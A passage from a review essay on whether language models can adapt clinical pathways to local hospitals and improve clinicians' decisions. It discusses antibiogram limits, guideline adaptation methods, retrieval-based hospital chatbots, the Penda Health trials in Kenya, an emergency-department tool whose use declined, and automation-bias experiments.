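Even an accurate table can mislead a reader who relies on it alone. A program that picked the drug with the highest score would choose nitrofurantoin, which scores 98% in both cities, higher than ceftriaxone. But nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections and cannot treat sepsis, because it does not reach useful levels in the blood.

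Smaller hospitals may not have enough data. SFVA, the veterans' hospital in San Francisco, notes that laboratory standards require 30 isolates before a hospital reports a percentage, and that it included some bacteria with fewer. Even with 30, if a drug stops 27 of them, the result is 90% but the true share could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. A pathway's writer could pool several years of data, as Nebraska did, and accept that some of it is older, or could borrow a neighbouring hospital's table, but someone has to decide which error is worse.

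### Methods of adaptation, and whether adaptation helps

ADAPTE is a method for producing a local guideline from existing ones. A group using it defines a question, searches for guidelines that answer it, and checks their quality, age and evidence. The group then asks whether each recommendation is acceptable and practical locally, decides whether to accept, change or reject it, and records the reason. Outside reviewers read the draft, and the group sets a date for updating it.

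In GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, a panel takes the evidence tables behind another group's recommendation, updates them and adds local information on patients' preferences, costs, fairness and feasibility. It can then adopt the recommendation unchanged, adapt it or write a new one. Two panels can agree on the evidence and still disagree about feasibility, as may have happened with the American and Queensland advice on intermediate-risk chest pain.

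Both methods suit a national body better than a busy emergency department, which may copy a flowchart and change only the phone numbers. Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2026) say in *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* that turning guidelines into decision-support software often takes 3 to 6 months of analysis and consultation, then another 3 to 6 months of building and testing. Saving some of that time is a large part of a model's appeal.

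There is little direct evidence that adapting a pathway to a hospital improves care. Studies usually compare pathways with previous or usual care, so any benefit could just as easily come from the training, the reminders or the extra attention as from the local details. Isolating the effect of adaptation would require a trial in which some hospitals used an adapted pathway and others used the same pathway unadapted. Many local changes need that kind of evidence to justify them, although matching the troponin cut-off to the assay does not.

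Correct local guidance does not guarantee adherence either. *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)* (Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with staff at a London teaching hospital who already knew its locally adapted antibiotic guidelines. With the guidelines open as PDF files, 7 of 15 wrote a fully accurate prescription. Most errors were in the dose or duration, and many came from misreading complicated flowcharts. The marking was strict, since nine days of treatment instead of ten counted as an error.

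### What models do with local documents

Models do not reliably use the local guideline even when told where the patient is. *GP or ChatGPT* compares six models with general practitioners from Ireland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Norway on 24 written cases. The models were told which country each case came from, and they chose the recommended antibiotic 59% to 100% of the time. But they often failed to cite the right national guideline, and for Norway they cited it in only 0% to 13% of cases.

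Giving a model the guideline itself makes a large difference to its accuracy. In *An antibiotic chatbot*, Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, gpt-oss-20b, the relevant parts of the Oxford hospitals' own infection guidelines. The model attempted 186 of 200 simulated questions and got 162 fully right, or 87% of those it attempted. Without the guidelines, the same model was fully right on 11%. The far more capable gpt-5.4, also without them, got 46% of all 200 questions fully right, compared with 81% for the small model that had them.

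The second part of the study is more convincing because at least two infection specialists reviewed the answers, whereas another language model marked the answers to the simulated questions. This part used 66 questions written by people. The guidelines covered 57 of them, and the model answered 46 of these fully correctly and 10 partly correctly. EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain* reports that about 14% of answers contained something incorrect, including unsuitable antibiotics and wrong doses. The guidelines did not cover the other nine questions, and the model identified only five of them as outside its scope.

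How a model searches also matters. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) tested the model Kimi K2.6 on 180 questions about a document collection at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. With no documents, it scored 10.7%, mostly by correctly saying that information was unavailable. With ten passages from a single fixed search, it scored 81.3%. When it could search repeatedly, read whole sections and run code, it scored 97.2%.

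That last figure is impressive, but it only partly measures local knowledge. Just 30 of the questions concerned the hospital's manuals and computer system, and the rest covered material such as national fee schedules and cancer guidelines. The development team also wrote the questions, with help from two Anthropic models.

An older system in São Paulo shows how retrieval can fail. In *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-4 to the antibiotic guide of the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein. The system retrieved a protocol in 100 of 120 responses, and 71% of those 100 counted as correct, or about 59% of all responses. The main fault was that it failed to find the correct protocol. The instructions may have contributed, since they told the model to use papers and websites when the protocols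 had no answer but also forbade any recommendation outside the protocols.

The best result comes from the London simulation, in which all 15 clinicians who used Ask Eolas, a tool that composes answers from the hospital's guidelines, prescribed accurately, compared with 9 of 15 who used an app that displays the same guidelines. With only 15 clinicians in the Ask Eolas group, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18%. Waldock and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, but Fisher's exact test on their counts gives about 0.017 against the app and 0.002 against the PDF files, so the advantage is still unlikely to be due to chance. The clinicians had to reach their own decision before they saw the tool's answer, a safeguard that a crowded department might drop.

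### Missing facts and missing judgement

The Oxford comparison shows that a hospital's documents give a model much of the local information it lacks. Retrieval could supply resistance tables, assay names and transfer agreements in the same way. The claim that only humans can supply context is therefore true only in the narrow sense that people have to collect these facts and keep them current, but they don't have to write the pathway.

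The model still makes some errors when it has the facts it needs. In the Hokkaido test, the hardest questions required filtering or counting, such as finding every hospital-payment category with a time limit of 30 days or more. With a fixed search, the model had every necessary passage for 32 responses to such questions, but only 12 were correct. When it could search for itself and run code, it scored 87.8% on this type of question. So at least some of the errors that looked like poor reasoning came from a lack of suitable tools.

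The Oxford model's weakness with kidney disease is closer to a failure of judgement. A patient with poor kidney function may need a smaller dose or a different drug, so the answer has to combine the infection guideline with facts about the patient. Eyre and colleagues used a small model that could run inside the hospital, and a stronger one might do better. It is more worrying when the model doesn't flag that a question lies outside the guideline, because the doctor gets a confident answer and no prompt to call a specialist.

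Local text can also be wrong. The meningitis table that Morales and colleagues reproduce lists the antibiotic daptomycin at 12 mg once a day. Doctors dose daptomycin by body weight, so someone probably left out "per kilogram" while copying or translating the table. At 12 mg per kilogram, a 70 kg patient would receive 840 mg, 70 times the printed dose. A pharmacist would probably notice this at once. A model instructed to follow the local protocol could repeat the figure with an accurate citation. A check against a national drug reference might catch the error.

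Other choices cannot be settled by consulting a document. Suppose the scanner closes at 8 p.m. and a patient with a possible brain bleed arrives at 9 p.m. The department could transfer every such patient, call in a radiographer, or keep low-risk patients under observation until morning. A model could list these options and estimate the number of transfers, but the hospital must decide how much risk and expense to accept, and it is legally responsible for its protocols.

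In Evolent's *AI-curated clinical pathways* (2024), chief medical officer Andrew Hertler makes a similar argument about cancer treatment, calling the weighing of evidence together with clinicians' experience "a distinctly human endeavor". Evolent sells services built around such pathways, and Hertler presents no test of the claim. He is more persuasive when he explains that trials rarely compare the available treatments directly, so a panel has to choose between them when the data do not settle which is better.

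The hospital studies don't test this claim either, because their models had to find and apply rules that staff had already written. Researchers could run a harder test by giving a model the Australian flowchart, a laboratory manual, the rotas and a year of scan times, and having it write the local pathway. They could leave out one essential fact, such as which assay the hospital uses, and see whether the model requested it or made it up.

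### Local variation that is only habit

People who know a hospital well also know its habits, some of which have no justification. A department may give two antibiotics because a former consultant preferred to, or keep patients overnight because the old troponin test was slow. Staff can easily mistake such a habit for a local need.

Past patient records can reveal some of what a pathway has to know about a hospital. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* describes a 2022 study that applied conventional machine learning, not a language model, to such records. At Stanford, doctors often gave emergency patients vancomycin with piperacillin-tazobactam. The program could have dropped vancomycin from 69% of those prescriptions without reducing the overall share of patients whose treatment covered their infection. In Boston, it would have replaced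 48% of ciprofloxacin prescriptions for urinary infections with a narrower-spectrum drug.

Habit explains only some of the excess. A doctor may reasonably add vancomycin for someone so ill that even a small chance of missing a resistant infection is too high. The program was also working on past records, and even with equal coverage overall, a few patients might have done worse on its choices. Still, if a program can narrow more than two thirds of the prescriptions for a combination, the hospital should ask why doctors use that combination so often.

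Local data can also encourage overtreatment. Decera Clinical reports growing concern that relying too heavily on antibiograms leads to broader prescribing and eventually more resistance. One likely reason is that doctors often treat simple infections without sending a sample, so the bacteria that reach the laboratory come disproportionately from complicated cases.

A language model that answers only from the hospital's documents will repeat the hospital's habits. Ask Eolas got a perfect score because its answers matched the London hospital's guidelines, and it would have got the same score if one of those guidelines had been out of date. A model without the local documents could be more useful for finding such habits. In the Oxford study, gpt-5.4 failed to match the local guidance fully on more than half of the questions. Most of those differences were probably the model's mistakes, but a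 few may have reflected Oxford preferences that other hospitals do not share.

A department could therefore ask a model to list every difference between its pathway and national guidance, then ask its own staff to give a reason for each one. ADAPTE already requires such reasons, and a model could make the comparison quick enough to repeat every year. "The scanner closes at eight" is a good reason to differ. If staff can't give one, the step may be an old habit or a response to an accident that nobody wrote up. Someone should ask the longest-serving nurses about it before the committee deletes it.

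## Whether a model's advice improves decisions and outcomes

Even when a model has the right assay, drug list and rotas, it helps patients only if clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. Researchers have tested this on written cases, in simulated consultations and in working clinics. Reviewers have often rated decisions made with a model more highly, but a trial with more than 9,000 patients did not show better patient outcomes.

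### Written cases and simulated patients

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American physicians, five of them in emergency medicine, each spent an hour on up to six written cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fits the data) from −4 to 8, so the results are consistent with either a modest benefit or a small harm.

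When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, it scored 92%, which was 16 points above the doctors without it after adjustment, although its score comes from only three runs through six cases. The researchers had refined their prompt beforehand, while the doctors wrote their own. Someone else had also already questioned and examined the patients and written down the findings, and the model could not have done all of that work. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better prompts or building the prompts into the software. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the trial is still a warning that a model's own score does not predict what doctors will achieve with it.

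*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to practice by making doctors ask for the information. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with difficult patients played by GPT-4o. In some of these, an assistant made by Medsys AI followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions and examinations. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of assisted consultations and 62% of the others, a difference of 12 points (interval 3 to 23). For the diagnosis they put first, the gain was 9 points and could have been due to chance.

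This is a better result than Goh's, but the comparison was easier. The doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, so access to a textbook might have produced part of the gain. The assistant ran partly on GPT-4o, which also simulated the patients, and it may have handled these tidy simulated answers better than it would handle answers from a frightened person. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI.

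The assistant's suggestions stayed on screen throughout, so doctors saw them while still forming their own view. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes the opposite order, in which physicians choose an answer, see the model's answer and its sources, then decide whether to change their own. Clinicians in the London test of Ask Eolas also had to decide first. Deciding first gives doctors an independent opinion to compare with the model's, but it takes time, and people can be reluctant to abandon a decision they have just made. Seeing the model's answer first may alert doctors to a diagnosis they would have missed, but it may also stop them from looking further. These studies differ in too many other ways to show which order is better. Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent evidence that gains may depend more on training and on how doctors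 and models work together than on access to a model.

### Fewer errors in the notes at Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the patient record, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the record to GPT-4o with a summary of the relevant guidelines and facts about Penda's clinics. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician can open or ignore, or red for a warning. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before going on, but still makes every decision.

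From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two halves over a reported 39,849 visits, although the paper's group counts add up to 39,579. Independent physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The table gives the results for March and April, with error rates calculated from the published reductions.

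| Kind of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

By the raters' standard, more than half of the visits without the tool involved a treatment error, and the tool prevented about seven such errors per 100 visits. The raters often disagreed about whether a note contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), but random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the record. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more down will make a history look better even if they asked the patient the same questions. OpenAI, which makes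 GPT-4o, also funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

The software alone did not produce the benefit. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, with an interval from −3% to 11%. Clinicians with the tool ended 35–40% of visits with a warning still red, about the same share as colleagues for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then made the software faster, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic to coach the others, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% in the tool group and stayed at 40% in the other. The share of visits that began with a red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. A hospital that buys the software without the coaching might get only the first month's results.

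When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients responded.

### The trial that counted treatment failures

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the AI Consult tool changed what happened to patients. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the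 patient's group.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted ratio favours the tool because it is below 1, even though the raw failure rate was higher with the tool.

The likely reason is that the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. Suppose that 4% of patients fail treatment at one clinic and 1% at another, and that the tool cuts both rates by a quarter. If 60% of the tool group but only 30% of the control group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without it. Adjustment is meant to correct for this, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics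 favoured the tool. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, which includes the possibility of no effect.

Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 32,000 patients, by a standard formula with the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. The team cites an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare, and it decided not to extend its own.

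The control group may also have benefited from the tool before the trial. Penda had introduced an earlier version in February 2024, and half its clinicians had the current version until four days before the trial began. If clinicians learned from the tool's warnings, as Korom and colleagues believe, some of that learning probably carried over into the control group and narrowed the difference between the groups.

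A panel rated the process of care in 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36), the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and the completeness of the note. But the trial found no improvement in specific actions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever, testing before giving malaria drugs, or diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these groups were small (only 315 patients counted towards the fever measure, for example), so the trial could have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and running the system around it.

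The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified, which suggests that they often did not make full use of sound advice.

No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool. The paper's abstract calls the tool safe, but its discussion cautions that the trial lacked the power to detect rare harms and that similar event rates are not evidence of equal safety.

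### Physicians who had met the patients

Reviewers in both Kenyan studies judged care from written records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked that method against the judgements of physicians who had examined the same patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient they wrote a care plan, received feedback from a model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, so nobody acted on either version. Later the physician rated both versions, labelled only A and B. A software fault had fixed the order of the labels for the early patients, so the ratings come from at most the last 491 visits.

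The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the feedback helped them provide better care. The physicians, however, saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and this share was only 0.9 percentage points lower after the feedback, a difference well within chance. The share of plans with a missing medication fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests with no likely clinical use rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

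As a second check, the researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms. The feedback led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and, by mistake, one that would have been positive. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests, which found one case of anaemia, and 15 urine tests, which found one infection.

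Specialists from a university hospital also reviewed the records of 59 patients and judged that the feedback had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined these patients rated the same plans and put the reduction at 4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The estimated benefit therefore depended on who rated the plans. Neither figure applies to the whole group, because the researchers had picked these patients for having physicians' harm ratings that were high or had changed sharply.

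Much of the disagreement seems to concern uncontrolled high blood pressure. The specialists valued the extra treatment the model recommended. The physicians on site may have thought it irrelevant to the patient's complaint, or doubted that the patient would continue it. The specialists had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better, so it is unclear who was right. The physicians' decisions were also an imperfect standard, since they failed to order tests for most of the anaemia cases.

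The health workers were only slightly better than random at choosing which of the model's suggestions to follow. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. By GPT-5's count, 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer. Giving the model the physician's own notes on the patient improved its advice on laboratory tests but left most of the gap.

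This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it studied a prototype in two clinics. It does not prove that the Kenyan reviewers were wrong, but it is a good reason to trust a rating of the notes less than a test result or the opinion of someone who was in the room.

### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

Even if the Kenyan clinicians did make better decisions, their patients' results might look the same, because many people who visit a primary care clinic recover with little treatment. Alastair Denniston, an author of the Kenyan trial, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In Penda's own figures, for example, raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients who responded said they were feeling better eight days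 later.

If one treatment error in 20 affects whether a patient recovers, preventing seven errors per 100 visits would prevent a bad outcome for three or four patients per 1,000. That is within the trial's range of 13 fewer failures to one more. The two Kenyan studies are therefore compatible, because the tool could have prevented as many errors as Korom and colleagues report and still produced a benefit too small for a trial of 9,691 patients to detect.

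Some of the benefit is also lost after the model gives its advice. If clinicians act on half of the useful warnings, and 70% of patients then buy the drug and take it properly, only 35% of the possible benefit is left. Other benefits come too late to be measured. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years from now, but it will hardly affect treatment failure within 14 days.

None of this is evidence of a benefit. A tool that improved only the notes would have produced much the same results. To distinguish such a tool from one that also helps patients, researchers need to measure what happens between the note and the outcome, such as whether patients with a confirmed infection received the right drug. The Kenyan trial included a few measures of this kind, and they did not change.

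### An emergency department where use declined

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models. The study followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes quicker with the tool, but this difference could have been due to chance.

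Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor opened it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opens it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% five hours later.

Yesil attributes the whole decline to fatigue. Fatigue fits the fall within a shift, although a department that fills up during the day would produce the same pattern. It does not explain the fall over four weeks, because doctors are no more tired at the start of a shift in the last week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or the early answers may not have been useful enough to justify the effort. The odds of doctors using the tool were also about three times as high for radiology consultations. Some doctors may have learned where it helped and used it only there,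 which would be reasonable.

The developers had claimed much more. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reported in July their claim that the system had cut the time needed to admit patients at Rambam hospital in Haifa by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The study used slightly different measures, and the developers may have been comparing with earlier months, when staffing and patient numbers were different. Still, saving an hour on each admission would probably shorten the average stay, unless few patients were admitted or the time was lost elsewhere.

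SHAKED and Penda's first version of AI Consult both depended on clinicians opening them. Clinicians used that version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) examined its uptake through usage records and interviews in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Penda responded by running the model automatically and interrupting clinicians only for red warnings. In an emergency department, these interruptions would add to the alerts that doctors already close unread. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of emergency and intensive care staff, lists alert fatigue, disrupted workflow and lack of trust among the reasons such tools are not adopted.

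### From primary care to the emergency department

The Kenyan trial excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, the patients for whom an emergency pathway matters most. Only 136 of its 9,347 analysed patients were over 55, and 60% had a fever or an infection. A tool could do well with the trial's patients and still be poor at deciding whether a 70-year-old with chest pain can go home.

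The clinicians differ too. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma probably make more errors that a model could catch than emergency physicians who have a specialist nearby. Richard Riley, a senior author of the trial, told the University of Birmingham that researchers still need to test the findings in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. Consultations in the trial also allowed more time, with a median of 11 minutes, compared with the three minutes or so that Alister Martin has with a chart.

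On the other hand, serious outcomes are more common in an emergency department, so a decision, good or bad, can make more difference there, and a trial is more practical. If 10% of patients with some complaint had a serious outcome and a tool reduced that to 8%, a trial would need about 6,400 patients to detect the change, not counting any extra needed because some patients share a doctor.

Such a trial should compare a pathway plus the tool with the pathway alone, because a department that uses the Queensland chest-pain form already has the thresholds and doses on paper, and a model that only repeats them adds nothing. The researchers should count missed heart attacks as well as hours in the department, since a tool can shorten the average stay by leading clinicians to send home patients who should be admitted.

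## How clinicians respond when a model's advice is wrong

Such a trial would report an average for each group, and a good average can hide cases in which a doctor dropped the right answer for the model's wrong one. Even a tool that gives mostly sound advice, such as the one in Kenya, is sometimes unsafe, and the harm from its unsafe advice depends on how often clinicians reject it.

### Errors of commission and omission

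Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, such as discharging a patient because a model gave the troponin cut-off for a different assay, and errors of omission, such as missing an abnormal ECG that the model's summary left out. Errors of commission are easier to count because researchers can record a clinician's own answer, show the model's answer, and see whether the clinician switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Researchers seem to have studied omissions less, but in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when an AI system missed a cancer.

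Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias. One is that a heavy workload leaves people less attention for checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research links the bias to multitasking, although it also occurs when people have only one task. People also tend to defer when they trust the system more than their own judgement, and a run of correct answers can build that trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

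Some of this deference is reasonable. If a model is right 95% of the time and each answer takes two minutes to verify, a doctor who checks 20 answers spends 40 minutes to find one error, on average. Few emergency doctors have that much time, but an error they miss could be a tenfold overdose.

Automation bias is much older than chatbots. In a 2017 meta-analysis cited by Rosbach and colleagues, faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely across tasks such as reading ECGs and giving drugs.

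### Radiologists and a pretend AI system

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment from before doctors had chatbots. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram, with no explanation or source. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

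| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so they differed mainly in how well they resisted wrong ones. Even the most experienced radiologists fully or partly followed enough wrong suggestions to misgrade more than half of those mammograms. If the percentages apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced group graded about 62% of them correctly, whereas copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. These radiologists followed the system's wrong suggestions but also overruled its correct ones fairly often.

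The study compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions but included no unaided readings, so harder images could account for part of the drop. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI markings. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

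A system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is also much worse than any a hospital would knowingly buy. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, real AI support for about 106,000 women raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 without lowering specificity. That trial measures the combined effect of the AI's right and wrong advice, while the mammography experiment shows how readers may behave when the AI's advice is wrong.

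### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

A chatbot's written reasoning gives a doctor more to examine than a suggested grade does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences, that tested whether physicians trained to examine this reasoning would still follow its errors. The 44 physicians, in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

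Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored it on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received partly wrong advice.

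Scores on the altered cases probably fell by much more than the average, which includes three cases with sound advice. If the whole drop came from the altered cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the others were unaffected, scores on these cases would have fallen by about 40 points among those who read the wrong advice.

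The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group. The course may have prevented many errors, though clearly not all. Errors that researchers insert may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes. Few doctors would keep using a tool that was seriously wrong in half of their cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 enrolled participants, so the results appear to leave out six. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the same team's later trial of behavioural nudges against the bias.

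### Two measures of reliance

The CORA study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded for every decision whether a doctor had the right answer first and then abandoned it, which neither of the earlier experiments shows. CORA is a retrieval-augmented system that searches European dermatology guidelines and a textbook, searches up to twice more if it rates the results as insufficient, and then writes an answer with citations. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

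| Physician's answer | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

The physicians got 521 of 736 decisions right without CORA (70.8%) and 608 right with it (82.6%). With CORA, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 87 correct decisions, or 11.8 percentage points. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

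Relative AI reliance is how often clinicians who are wrong switch to the model's answer when it is correct. The physicians were wrong and CORA was right in 171 decisions, and the physicians switched in 110 of them (64.3%). Relative self-reliance is how often clinicians who are right keep their answer when the model is wrong. The physicians were right and CORA was wrong in 48 decisions, and the physicians kept their answer in 31 of them (64.6%). The ideal is 100% on both measures. A physician who copied every answer from CORA would score 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, so these physicians were clearly using some judgement.

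The 48 decisions account for only 17 of the 23 reversals. The counts imply that in the other six, the physician switched from a right answer to a wrong one even though CORA had agreed with the right one, so wrong advice cannot be the cause. The physician may have misread a cited passage or had second thoughts.

The counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying it. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 alone also did better than doctors using it. Copying is still a poor policy for a hospital, because nobody would catch the 12.5% of decisions that CORA got wrong.

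Dermatologists in an earlier German study made the opposite mistake. They resisted nearly all AI advice, which is the main reason they resisted wrong advice well. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 85.6% of the time (487 of 569, "relative self-reliance"). But when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched only 10.0% of the time (139 of 1,384, "relative AI reliance"). They therefore made 139 corrections and 82 reversals, a net gain of 57 in about 5,350 decisions, which matches the reported improvement of 1%.

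### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

The physicians' ratings of CORA's citations predicted what they did next.

| Measure | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative AI reliance | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians almost always kept their correct answer when they found no support for a wrong one. When they thought a passage supported the wrong answer, they gave up the correct one in 15 of 23 decisions.

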